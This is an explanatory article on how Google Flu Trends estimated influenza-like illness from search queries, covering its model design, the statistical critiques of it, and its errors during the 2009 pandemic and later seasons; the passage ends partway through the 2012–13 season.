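# Google Flu Trends: how search-based flu estimates went wrong, and how their curves are used to test forecasting models

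## How flu is counted, and why search data looked useful

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a web service that estimated current flu activity from Google searches. Google launched it in the United States in 2008, later extended it to more than two dozen countries, and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. GFT missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic and greatly overestimated flu levels in later seasons. Statisticians now cite it as a standard example of a model that becomes less accurate when the behaviour behind its data changes. Researchers also use its archived estimates, including weekly curves for 97 US cities, to test time-series forecasting methods.

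GFT's designers tried to estimate the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s official figure for the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms, before the CDC could publish it. This figure is not a count of infections. Any judgement of GFT therefore depends on what the figure measures and how late it comes out.

### Influenza-like illness and influenza

CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, the agency's account of its methods, defines influenza-like illness (ILI) as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) together with a cough, a sore throat or both. Throughout GFT's lifetime, the definition also required that the doctor know of no cause other than influenza, a condition CDC dropped starting with the 2021–22 season. Under either definition, the count includes patients with other respiratory infections that cause the same symptoms.

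Influenza-like illness (ILI) only partly overlaps with influenza. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) cites studies in which the share of ILI patients who tested positive for influenza during the flu season ranged from 20% to 70%. ILI counts also miss some influenza cases, because people in certain age and risk groups can have the virus without the typical symptoms.

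Laboratories separately report to CDC each week how many respiratory specimens they tested for influenza and how many were positive. The tests identify the virus, but the results depend on whom doctors choose to test, so they are not a count of infections in the population either.

The ILI figures come from the Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet), a voluntary network of clinics and other outpatient providers. About 4,000 of them now report in a given week. Each provider sends CDC two numbers, its visits for ILI and its visits for any reason, and the basic statistic is the ratio:

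ILI percentage = 100 × (visits for ILI ÷ all visits)

Some states have more participating providers than their population would warrant, so CDC calculates national and regional figures by averaging each state's percentage of visits for ILI, weighted by population. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, republishes the data. Its documentation, *FluView (ILINet)*, includes the record for the first week of 2015, when 1,958 providers reported 771,835 visits, 31,483 of them for ILI. The unweighted percentage is 4.08%, and the population-weighted percentage is 4.21%.

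Because all visits are in the denominator, the percentage can rise when fewer people come in for other reasons, even if no more people have flu-like illness. It also doesn't drop to zero when influenza is nearly absent. CDC computes a baseline by averaging the ILI percentage over the quiet weeks of the previous three seasons and adding two standard deviations. For 2025–26, the national baseline was 3.1%, and regional baselines ranged from 2.0% in the central plains to 4.5% in the region that includes New York.

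### Late figures, revised figures

A surveillance week ends on a Saturday. Providers then send in their counts, CDC combines them, and the new figures typically come out on a Friday. The figures are six days old when published and twelve days old by the following Thursday, the day before the next release. This fits the lag of one to two weeks given in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, in which Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues at Google and CDC described GFT's first model. CDC still publishes its figures with a delay. Its *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending 21 November came out on Monday 30 November, after the Thanksgiving holiday.

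The first published figure is also provisional. Some providers report late and others correct earlier reports, so CDC recomputes past weeks as the reports come in. The 2015 record above comes from the October 2017 version, 143 weeks after the week it describes. Delphi keeps the successive versions, so researchers can test a model on past seasons with the figures available at the time. Using the final figures would give the model information that nobody had then.

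### Nowcasts and forecasts

A nowcast estimates the current week's value before the official figure appears, while a forecast predicts the value for a later week. On 3 March 2008, an early version of Google's model estimated that ILI in the mid-Atlantic states had peaked in week 8 of the year and was falling sharply in weeks 9 and 10. Week 10 had begun only the day before, so its value was a nowcast. An estimate made that day for the last week of March would have been a forecast. Ginsberg and colleagues reported that the official data later confirmed the peak and the decline.

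GFT was a nowcasting system, meaning that it estimated flu activity for the week in progress. People often say that it "failed to forecast" flu, which is imprecise because it made no predictions about future weeks. CDC does publish forecasts, which now cover hospital admissions. In its report of 30 November 2026, CDC forecast 10,900 to 41,400 new admissions for the week ending 12 December.

Nowcasting is easier than forecasting in one respect, because people are already ill and already searching. But it is often fairly accurate simply to assume that ILI has changed little since the last published figure. A nowcast is useful only when it improves on that assumption, and it can improve on it most when an epidemic is rising or falling fast.

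### Stationary series and drift

Many statistical methods assume that the past of a series resembles its future. The usual formal version of this is (weak) stationarity. A series y is stationary if, for every week t and every gap of k weeks,

mean(yₜ) = μ, variance(yₜ) = σ², covariance(yₜ, yₜ₋ₖ) = γₖ

where μ, σ² and γₖ do not depend on t. In words: the average level, the spread, and the dependence on the value k weeks earlier are the same wherever in the series one looks. In a nonstationary series at least one of them changes over time. Weekly ILI is nonstationary in an obvious way, since its average level in January is well above that in July, and the epidemics also differ in size and timing from year to year.

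Drift is a different matter. It concerns the relation between a model's input and its target. GFT's input was a query fraction, meaning the searches for a chosen set of queries divided by all searches in the same place and week. Write xₜ for the query fraction and yₜ for the ILI percentage, and suppose that a straight line connects them:

yₜ = aₜ + bₜxₜ + error

A fixed model estimates a and b once, from past data, and keeps those values. If the true aₜ or bₜ later changes, which is called drift, the model becomes less accurate. As an invented example, suppose that the line runs through zero and that an ILI level of 2% used to correspond to one flu search in every thousand. A frightening news story then leads healthy people to search as well, so the same 2% corresponds to two flu searches in every thousand. The fixed model now estimates ILI at 4%, when it is still 2%.

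So a nonstationary series need not defeat a fixed model. If searches rise and fall in constant proportion to ILI, the model can follow the most irregular epidemic. Drift can equally well spoil a model while the target series itself behaves just as it always has. (Virologists use "antigenic drift" for the gradual change of the virus, which is unrelated.)

### Three ways to score an estimate

Let yₜ be the true value in week t, ŷₜ the estimate, and n the number of weeks. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss:

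MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷₜ − yₜ|

The root mean square error (RMSE) squares the misses before averaging, then takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷₜ − yₜ)²]

For ILI, RMSE and MAE are both in percentage points. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the gap between them grows when a few weeks have very large errors. A model that is badly wrong only at the peak of the season will therefore look worse on RMSE than on MAE.

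Correlation measures something else, namely how closely two series move together. With m and m̂ for the averages of the true values and the estimates,

r = Σ (ŷₜ − m̂)(yₜ − m) ÷ √[Σ (ŷₜ − m̂)² × Σ (yₜ − m)²]

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. Because the formula subtracts each series' average and divides by its spread, multiplying every estimate by a positive constant does not change r. Five weeks of invented data illustrate this.

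| Week | True ILI (%) | Estimate A (%) | Estimate B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| MAE | | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| RMSE | | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Estimate A is double the true value every week, so it correlates perfectly with the truth. Estimate B correlates less well but is never more than half a point off, so a hospital planning its beds would want B. Halving A would make it exact, but someone would need recent true values to learn the factor of two.

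Much of the early evidence for search-based surveillance consists of correlations, which vary with the measure the estimates are compared with. Ortiz and colleagues compared GFT's estimates with the two official measures, ILINet and the percentage of laboratory tests positive for influenza, over 166 weeks in the five seasons from 2003–04 to 2007–08. The correlation between GFT and ILINet was 0.94, which is unsurprising because Google had fitted the model to ILINet data from most of that period. The correlation between GFT and the laboratory measure was only 0.72, lower than the 0.85 between ILINet and the laboratory measure.

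Part of that gap comes from a few unusual weeks, most of them in the 2003–04 season, which was early and intense. Without the most influential weeks in each comparison, the correlation with the laboratory data was 0.82 for GFT and 0.86 for ILINet. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the season's severity may have changed how people searched, when they went to the doctor and whom doctors tested. If so, the relationship between searches and influenza was already unstable before GFT launched publicly.

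### Search data before Google Flu Trends

Epidemiologists had long looked for signals that arrive faster than doctors' reports. They had tried sales of over-the-counter remedies, calls to nurse advice lines and school absences. Web use was another possible signal. *Detecting Disease Outbreaks in Mass Gatherings Using Internet Data* (Yom-Tov, Borsa and colleagues, 2014) reviews an early study that counted visits to influenza articles on a health website. The counts clearly correlated with CDC's data but would not have revealed an outbreak any sooner.

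Gunther Eysenbach, a health informatics researcher in Toronto, got a more encouraging result in 2006. Google did not share its search data with outsiders, so he bought an advertisement that appeared when someone in Canada searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms" (Eysenbach 2009, *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*). As the advertiser, he received statistics from Google on searches and clicks. According to Yom-Tov and colleagues, the number of clicks correlated at between 0.85 and 0.91 with the numbers of influenza tests and positive results, and matched the following week's cases more closely than the same week's. Clicks also ran a week ahead of visits to the doctors in Canada's reporting network, which Eysenbach attributes to people often consulting the internet before they go to a doctor. He had earlier tried to detect the 2003 SARS outbreak from searches but failed, apparently because the method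 was not sensitive enough.

Two years later a team with access to actual search logs took up the question. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance*, used searches on Yahoo from March 2004 to May 2008. They counted US queries containing "flu" or "influenza", left out those that also contained words such as "bird", "avian" or "pandemic", and in one version removed vaccination searches too. Then they divided by all US searches, which gives a query fraction much like the one GFT would use. Their targets were the rate of laboratory cultures positive for influenza and the number of deaths from pneumonia and influenza. For each target they fitted

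targetₜ = b₀ + b₁ × searchesₜ₋ₓ + b₂ × t + error

with the searches taken x weeks earlier, for every x from 0 to 10. They compared the fits by R², the share of the target's variation that the fitted line accounts for.

| Searches taken | R², positive cultures | R², deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same week | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 1 week earlier | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 3 weeks earlier | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 5 weeks earlier | 0.39 | 0.42 |
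| 10 weeks earlier | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Polgreen and colleagues concluded that searches precede positive cultures by one to three weeks and deaths by up to five. The table clearly shows the lead for deaths, but deaths from influenza come some weeks after infection, so a prompt count of cases should show a similar lead. The evidence for cultures is weaker. The best fit, with searches one week earlier, had an R² of 0.4723, compared with 0.4672 for searches in the same week, and each model was scored on the same four years of data used to fit it. The relationship also varied considerably by region. With searches two weeks earlier, R² for cultures was 0.57 in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, but 0.17 in the mid-Atlantic states.

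The later comparison by Ortiz and colleagues gives little support to the idea that searches rise before infections do. GFT's correlation with national laboratory data was 0.72 for the same week, 0.69 for laboratory data one week later and 0.66 for data two weeks later. The correlation rose with the gap only in 2003–04, from 0.67 for the same week to 0.82 at two weeks. The dependable advantage of search data was probably faster reporting. Google could process its logs within about a day, while CDC needed a week or two to gather reports from clinics.

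Polgreen and colleagues acknowledged that four years is a short record for an annual epidemic, and that a news report or a celebrity's illness can lead healthy people to search for flu terms. They thought such surges would be easy to identify and would pass quickly, because most news cycles are short. They also pointed out that the work required query logs, which search companies seldom released; two of the four authors worked at Yahoo.

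## The first model, 2008: from 50 million queries to one number

Polgreen and colleagues had picked their search terms by hand, but Google's engineers used data to select theirs. Rajan Patel, Jeremy Ginsberg and Matthew Mohebbi took up the idea in 2007 and needed about a year to build, tune and validate a model, according to *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data* (Friedman, 2013). Patel avoided choosing terms by hand because guesses could have missed useful ones.

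### How Google chose the queries

Ginsberg and colleagues started with five years of logs containing hundreds of billions of searches. They took the 50 million most common US queries on any subject and counted each one by week and state. A query was an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were counted separately. They converted each count into a query fraction.

The target was the ILI percentage that CDC published for each of nine US regions. CDC gave no regional figures outside the flu season, which left 128 usable weeks per region between 28 September 2003 and 11 March 2007.

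The team then tested every query alone. For each region they fitted a one-variable model to 96 of the 128 weeks, used it to estimate ILI in the other 32, and calculated the correlation between those estimates and CDC's figures. They did this four times, holding out a different 32 weeks each time. Nine regions and four rounds gave 36 correlations per query. To average them, the team first applied the Fisher transformation,

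z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

which stretches the scale near 1. Correlations of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 become 1.10, 1.47 and 2.65, so the step from 0.90 to 0.99 counts for much more than the step from 0.80 to 0.90. The average z was the query's score. One model for each query in each region makes 450 million models, and Google spread the work over hundreds of machines.

The team chose not to remove unrelated queries before ranking them. Filtering might have thrown out useful queries, and unrelated queries at the top of the ranking would have been a sign that the method did not work.

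Next they summed the query fractions of the top-ranked queries, trying sums of up to 100 queries, and checked how well each sum estimated the held-out ILI figures. The average correlation was highest with the top 45 queries, so those became the model. The correlation fell steeply when query 81, "oscar nominations", was added.

Google did not publish the 45 queries, but the paper sorts the top 100 by topic. The table below combines some of its categories. Volume is the percentage of all searches for the top 100 queries.

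| Topic | Top 45: queries | Top 45: volume | Next 55: queries | Next 55: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications of influenza and their symptoms | 15 | 20.4 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Influenza itself and its symptoms | 13 | 8.9 | 13 | 4.1 |
| Remedies and medicines | 14 | 11.9 | 11 | 9.3 |
| Related diseases and their symptoms | 3 | 8.3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Unrelated to influenza | 0 | 0 | 19 | 28.4 |

The selection procedure used no medical knowledge, yet all 45 queries it chose concerned illness or its treatment. But influenza and its symptoms account for only 18% of the search volume in the model, and complications for 41%. A later evaluation by Google and CDC staff, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), reports that only 14% of the original queries contained the word "flu". The few queries listed there include "symptoms of flu", "symptoms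 of bronchitis" and the misspelling "pnumonia".

Because the model used a plain sum, the most popular queries had the most influence, whether or not they were the best indicators. A single query that stopped tracking flu could distort the whole estimate. Lampos, Miller and colleagues, some of them members of Google's own flu team, call merging all queries into one variable a clear disadvantage in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015).

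### The equation, and one week worked through

Write P for the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, and Q for the summed query fraction. The model is

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

where β₀ is the intercept, β₁ the coefficient and ε the error. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

A share of 50% has a logit of 0, a share of 2% has one of −3.89, and smaller shares have more negative logits. Any number the right-hand side gives converts back to a share between 0 and 100%. A straight line fitted to the raw percentages could give a negative share.

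The copy of the paper that Ginsberg and colleagues put on Google's website includes the intercept, but the equation printed in *Nature* omits it. The printed equation is probably abbreviated, since a model without an intercept would have to predict an ILI share of 50% whenever the query fraction was 50%.

Suppose 0.2% of a region's searches in one week are for one of the 45 queries, and use the invented coefficients β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 0.9.

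1. The logit of the query fraction is ln(0.002 ÷ 0.998) = −6.21.
2. The model gives logit(P) = 2 + 0.9 × (−6.21) = −3.59.
3. Converting back, P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^3.59) = 0.027, so the estimate is that 2.7% of visits are for ILI.

If the query fraction doubles to 0.4%, the estimate rises to 4.9%, slightly less than double, because the invented coefficient is below 1.

In the final fit, Ginsberg and colleagues pooled 128 weeks of data from each of the nine regions (1,152 data points) and estimated one coefficient for the whole country. They then used the same equation for any region or state, changing only the query fraction.

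### Fit and validation

The team kept the most recent 42 weeks of CDC data out of query selection and fitting, and used them for a final test.

| Data | Period | Weeks | Correlation with official ILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine regions, training | 28 Sept 2003 – 11 Mar 2007 | 128 each | mean 0.90 (0.80 to 0.96) |
| Nine regions, validation | 18 Mar 2007 – 11 May 2008 | 42 each | mean 0.97 (0.92 to 0.99) |
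| Utah, validation | 18 Mar 2007 – 11 May 2008 | 42 | 0.90 |

Utah is there because CDC did not publish ILI figures for individual states, and Utah's health department supplied its own.

The model did better on new data than on the data used to fit it, though models usually do worse. This is most likely because the validation weeks were easier. The training weeks span four winters, including the early, intense 2003–04 season, while the validation weeks cover little more than one. When a series is mostly one large rise and fall, any estimate that rises and falls at the right time will correlate strongly with it, even if it gets the height of the peak wrong.

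The test was also not fully blind. During the 2007–08 season the team ran preliminary versions of the model and shared the results with CDC every week, so they had seen how earlier designs performed on most of the validation period. CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) describes one earlier design, from a draft of the paper, which used 53 queries and a separate model for each region and reached a correlation of 0.85 in Utah.

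### Winter queries and chance matches

"High school basketball" was among the top 100 queries. American schools play basketball in winter, so searches for it rise and fall at roughly the same time as influenza. Because the queries were ranked by correlation, this shared timing could raise a query's rank just as a real connection with illness could. Of the 55 queries after the top 45, 19 were unrelated to influenza, and those 19 made up more than half of the group's search volume.

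The basketball query stayed out of the model because it ranked below the cutoff of 45 queries. The published method includes no step for removing such queries by hand, though critics have since written that Google did so. Testing on held-out weeks can't expose a winter query, because basketball and flu both return every winter. The error shows only when an epidemic arrives at an unusual time. Later models had the same problem. In one that Lampos and colleagues built, a cluster of queries around "nba injury report" influenced the estimates for the peak of the 2012–13 season more than the cluster about flu did.

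Basketball searches follow the flu season because both fall in winter. With enough candidates, other queries will match the ILI curve by chance alone, and Google tested 50 million queries against 1,152 data points, or about 43,000 queries per data point.

How good would the luckiest match be? If two series of n independent, normally distributed values have nothing to do with each other, their squared correlation follows a known distribution, Beta(½, (n − 2)/2). *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) sets out this result and adds that, for a fixed n, the largest correlation can get close to 1 as the number of candidates grows. From the distribution one can calculate the correlation that, on average, one unrelated query in 50 million would exceed:

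| Independent observations | Correlation exceeded by one query in 50 million |
|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.91 |

The 1,152 data points behind the model's correlation of 0.90 were far from independent. Each week's ILI percentage is close to the previous week's, and the nine regions have their epidemics at about the same time. Four winters of such data may contain only a few dozen independent observations, perhaps fewer. Chance alone produces high correlations with so few observations, but it could not have come anywhere near 0.90 with 1,152 independent ones.

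The calculation is also rough in the other direction, because many of the 50 million queries are variants of one another and the number of separate candidates was smaller. But with 1 million candidates instead of 50 million, the figure for 128 observations falls only from 0.46 to 0.41. Requiring a query to fit all nine regions helped more, as Ginsberg and colleagues argued, though only to the extent that the regions differed.

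The list of topics is the best evidence that the matches were not luck. If 45 queries had been drawn at random from everything Americans search for, they would not all be about illness. But the basketball problem could still exist in a milder form. Bronchitis and strep throat are common in winter whether or not influenza is circulating, so queries about them partly track the season. This may or may not explain GFT's later errors.

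### What the design left out

The model did not use recent CDC figures, although by the time Google estimated a given week, CDC had usually published the ILI percentage for two weeks earlier. If the estimates were too high for two months running, the model had no way to correct them.

Ginsberg and colleagues also do not describe a schedule for refitting the model or reselecting the queries. The equation did not include the time of year. In an exchange with critics, the team acknowledged that, as a result, the model typically underestimated ILI in the week of Thanksgiving, when people's search habits change.

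The team fitted the model without summer data. They produced estimates for the months outside the flu season but had no regional CDC figures to check them against. This mattered within a year, when a pandemic began in spring and the model missed its first wave.

Google deliberately kept the 45 queries secret. Lyn Finelli, head of surveillance in CDC's influenza division, told CIDRAP News that people might change their behaviour if they knew the terms, which would make the estimates less accurate. That worry was reasonable, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the list for queries that tracked winter rather than flu, or noticing when the search pattern for one of the 45 changed unexpectedly.

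Ginsberg and colleagues foresaw some ways the estimates could go wrong. They wrote that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alarm, and that in a pandemic, searches by worried but healthy people might lead the model to overestimate ILI. They presented the system as a prompt for further investigation and said it could not replace laboratory tests or the existing surveillance networks.

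### The launch

Google announced Flu Trends on 11 November 2008, and the *Nature* paper appeared online eight days later. The public site had a map of the states and a national chart that included earlier seasons for comparison. The draft paper suggested that estimates for large cities might follow.

The reception was warm, notably at CDC, whose staff had helped write the paper. Finelli said that CDC would look at the estimates daily or several times a week and alert state and local health departments to anything unusual. CDC had never before used a surveillance system based on the public's internet searches. Scientific American's *Google Flu Trends* quotes her as saying that it could conceivably give "as early a warning of an outbreak as any system".

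The day after the launch, Google credited the unusually severe 2003–04 season with helping it find "a more accurate, reliable set of flu-related terms" (*How we help track flu trends*, 2008). A large epidemic gives a clear signal to match, but Ortiz and colleagues later found that the relation between GFT and laboratory data was most unusual in that season.

### The first outside checks

The earliest detailed criticism came from people who ran a competing system, a network of state and local health departments that collected daily counts of visits for fever and respiratory illness, many of them to emergency departments. Olson, Baer and colleagues sent Google's team a draft of *Searching for better flu surveillance?* on 16 January 2009. Their data covered 31 million visits in five states and three large cities between October 2006 and November 2008.

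Over whole seasons, Google's estimates and the health departments' data matched CDC's ILI figures almost equally well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. Google's state estimates also agreed well with the departments' data. In the first half of each season, however, the departments' data followed CDC's figures more closely than Google's estimates did, and Google's seemed to lag behind the early rise. Olson and colleagues concluded that the search data followed epidemics already under way more than they detected new ones. They also called CDC's delay of one to two weeks a straw man, because local departments already had visit data within a day or so.

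Google's team replied that correlations over a few early weeks are unstable and that the Thanksgiving week accounted for most of the gap. Olson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fixed ten-week window and without Thanksgiving. The gap shrank, but in 2007–08 the health departments' data still had the higher correlation until the fifth week of 2008. This is modest evidence, because it covers only two seasons and again relies on correlation, but it concerns the part of the season when an early warning would be most useful.

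Jurgen Doornik, an econometrician at Oxford, asked how large GFT's errors were and whether a simpler method would have done better. His paper, *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data* (Doornik, 2010), is dated April 2010, but he had circulated earlier versions and told Google of his findings in the summer of 2009. For the United States as a whole, he found correlations of 0.92 up to July 2007 and 0.98 over the next 42 weeks, in line with the published ones, but also long stretches of systematic error. GFT underestimated most seasonal peaks and was too high in November and December 2008.

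For comparison, Doornik built two models that used no search data. One estimated ILI from its values the previous week, six weeks earlier, and at the same time the year before. The other combined recent values with calendar terms, including ones for winter, summer and holidays. Both used CDC figures that were two weeks old, as anyone would have had to at the time.

He also tried a simple correction to GFT itself, which takes the last published ILI figure and adds only the change that GFT shows since then:

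corrected estimateₜ = ILIₜ₋₂ + (GFTₜ − GFTₜ₋₂)

Suppose CDC's figure for two weeks ago is 3%, and GFT estimated 4% for that week and 5% for now. The corrected estimate is 3% + (5% − 4%) = 4%, so a constant error of one point cancels out. Doornik applied the same arithmetic to logits.

The table gives his results for the national ILI percentage. MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) is the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value.

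| Estimate | RMSE, 2007–08 | MAPE, 2007–08 | RMSE, 2008–09 | MAPE, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GFT | 0.58 | 18% | 0.62 | 30% |
| Past ILI only | 0.54 | 12% | 0.46 | 14% |
| Past ILI and calendar | 0.36 | 10% | 0.41 | 12% |
| GFT corrected with ILI two weeks old | 0.38 | 13% | 0.38 | 14% |
| Average of the calendar model and a search model | 0.27 | 9% | 0.25 | 9% |

The second period runs to the end of June 2009 and so includes the start of the pandemic, which counts heavily against GFT. The first period is more informative because it is essentially the season on which Ginsberg and colleagues had validated their model. In the same months that GFT reached a correlation of 0.98, its typical error was more than 50% larger than that of a model built from past CDC figures and the calendar. Doornik's models probably look a little better than they should, because he used the CDC's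 revised figures, whereas a real-time system would have had only the provisional ones.

The last row of the table shows that searches still contained useful information. Doornik built the search model in that row from 18 terms on Google Trends, a public service that reports relative search volumes. The terms included "cough", "high fever", "tiredness" and "child care". Averaging this model with the calendar model gave the smallest errors in the table, well below those of the calendar model alone.

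Google replaced the original model in September 2009. Doornik describes the change as a response to the errors of that spring, while Cook and colleagues call it a planned annual update.

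## The errors, 2009 to 2013

### The first wave of the 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza, pandemic A/H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. On 29 April Google released experimental estimates for Mexico. Jeremy Ginsberg and Matt Mohebbi wrote in *Experimental Flu Trends for Mexico* (2009) that flu-related searches in Mexico City had been rising since early in the week of 19 April, though they had no official data to check this against. Their US estimates were "still generally low", as they expected with so few confirmed cases.

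That week, ILI visits jumped across much of the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) later compared GFT with official data over ten seasons. By its figures, national ILI reached 2.7% that spring, while GFT estimated 1.5%. From May to August, GFT's national estimates stayed below the normal level for the time of year. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the 2009 critique by Olson and colleagues.

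To measure how much of an epidemic GFT had registered, they first estimated what the ILI percentage would have been without one. They used Serfling regression, which fits a smooth yearly wave to the data. In its simplest form, with t counting weeks,

baselineₜ = a + b × t + c × sin(2πt/52) + d × cos(2πt/52)

The excess in a given week is the observed percentage minus this baseline, and the sum of the weekly excesses measures the size of the epidemic. Olson and colleagues did the sum for GFT and for the official data, then divided one by the other:

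excess ratio = total excess in GFT ÷ total excess in official ILI

A ratio of 1 would mean that GFT had registered the whole epidemic. For spring 2009 the national ratio was 0.03.

The gap was widest in New York City, where the wave was larger than any other epidemic of the decade. ILI reached 14.3% of emergency department visits there, while GFT's estimate for New York State was 1.4%. Public alarm may explain part of the gap. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people sought care more readily for mild illness in the first weeks of the pandemic, and Olson and colleagues accept that visit data can be biased when the public is worried. GFT had also never been fitted to emergency department data. But neither point explains the national error, because the national target was the share of doctor visits that were for ILI, including visits prompted by alarm.

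### The rebuilt model

Google switched to a new model on 24 September 2009. The method was largely the same, but Google added data from 29 March to 13 September 2009 to the earlier training seasons and considered less common queries. The new model used about 160 queries, compared with about 40 in the old one by Cook and colleagues' count. Together, the new model's queries had only a quarter of the search volume of the old model's, and 11 queries appeared in both.

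| Query category | Share of volume, 2008 model | Share of volume, 2009 model |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza complications | 42% | 6% |
| Symptoms of a complication | 6% | 11% |
| Specific influenza symptoms, such as "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General influenza symptoms, such as "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Terms for influenza | under 1% | 3% |
| Cold and flu remedies | 12% | 4% |
| Antibiotics | 12% | 0% |
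| Related diseases | 16% | under 1% |

The share of queries containing the word "flu" rose from 14% to 72%. Google still left out queries such as "swine flu", because they had not correlated with ILI in earlier seasons.

Cook and colleagues also built models from single queries and categories to find which queries were behind the old model's underestimates. Estimates from "symptoms of flu" kept tracking ILI closely through the pandemic, but those from "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were much too low, especially in the autumn. All but one of the categories gave estimates that were too low. Searches for influenza by name increased in the early months, but they made up only about 1% of the old model's volume.

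The mix of searches kept changing after that. Specific symptoms accounted for 39% of the new model's volume before the pandemic, 28% in the first wave and 20% in the second. General symptoms accounted for 30%, 28% and 38% over the same periods. The changes happened to offset one another, and the total still followed ILI.

The next table gives both models' scores against national ILI, with RMSE in percentage points.

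| Period | Correlation, 2008 model | Correlation, 2009 model | RMSE, 2008 model | RMSE, 2009 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, from Sept 2003 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| First wave, 29 March to 2 August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.945 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, 2 August to 31 December 2009 | 0.916 | 0.985 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Both waves | 0.912 | 0.989 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The old model's estimates correlated poorly with ILI in the first wave, and the correlation recovered in the second, but their RMSE was nearly three times as high in the second wave. The estimates peaked in the right week in October but far too low, and over the whole pandemic they were below actual ILI by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Cook and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model "did perform well during the second wave", which is true only of its timing. The public did not see most of those autumn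 estimates because Google had already replaced the model.

The new model's training data included the entire first wave and the first six weeks of the second, so its score of 0.945 shows only that it could fit the spring wave after the fact. Olson and colleagues calculated that the model's back-dated estimates captured 94% of the spring excess nationally, but only 71% in the Mid-Atlantic states and 28% in New York City.

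The new model did well nationally from late September. Its estimates peaked in the same week as CDC's, at 7.1% compared with 7.7%, although its estimate of the total excess for the autumn was 26% too low.

Cook and colleagues left the weeks of 27 April and 3 May out of their calculations because of the intense media coverage. They found a first-wave correlation of 0.290 for the old model, which is equivalent to an R² of 0.08. Olson and colleagues, who kept those weeks and started their period four weeks later, report an R² of 0.91 for the same model. The results probably differ so much because searches and doctor visits both jumped at the end of April and then subsided, so a few weeks largely determine the correlation. GFT's estimates included only 3% of the excess, which neither figure shows.

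Anyone checking these results also has to know which model produced the numbers. When Google changed models, it replaced the historical estimates on its site with the new model's back-dated ones, so its estimates for spring 2009 looked much more accurate there than they had at the time. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) later found, in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, that a download file Google had labelled as the 2009 model applied to earlier years contained the 2008 model's estimates.

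### Agreement with laboratory tests

All of these errors are measured against influenza-like illness (ILI). Ortiz and colleagues found that, in the five seasons before the pandemic, GFT followed confirmed influenza much less closely than it followed ILI. R² was 0.88 between GFT and ILI, but only 0.51 between GFT and the percentage of laboratory tests positive for influenza. The correlations differed widely from season to season.

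| Season | GFT and ILI | GFT and laboratory tests | ILI and laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2004–05 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2005–06 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 2006–07 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 2007–08 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

GFT's agreement with ILI hardly changed from one season to the next, so it didn't show how well GFT was tracking the virus. Google validated GFT on the 2007–08 season, one of only two in which GFT, ILI and confirmed influenza all agreed closely. Validating it on 2005–06 would have produced almost the same correlation with ILI but a much lower one with confirmed influenza.

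The seasonal correlations are imprecise because each season has only about 33 weeks of data. For 2003–04, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between GFT and laboratory tests runs from 0.43 to 0.82. ILI did not track laboratory tests better than GFT everywhere. In the region made up of Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, the correlation with laboratory tests over the five seasons was 0.69 for GFT and 0.64 for ILI.

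The gap matters because doctors and health departments use flu surveillance to make decisions that depend on the virus, such as when to give antiviral drugs. CDC also uses laboratory results, among other data, to estimate flu deaths. A rise in GFT could mean more influenza, more of some other infection or more searching by healthy people, and there was no way to tell which from the estimate alone. Ortiz and colleagues concluded that in unusual seasons, when laboratory data are lacking, ordinary ILI surveillance may be more accurate than GFT.

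### The winter of 2012–13

GFT seemed reliable for a while after the pandemic. In *Google Disease Trends*, Google's engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues reported a mean absolute error of 0.30 percentage points from the 2008 launch to the start of the 2012–13 season. They put the largest error at 1.13 points, in the week of 1 January 2012, when GFT estimated 2.86% and CDC reported 1.74%. That maximum probably relies on back-dated estimates for spring 2009, because the published ones had a larger error, about 1.2 points too low at the peak.

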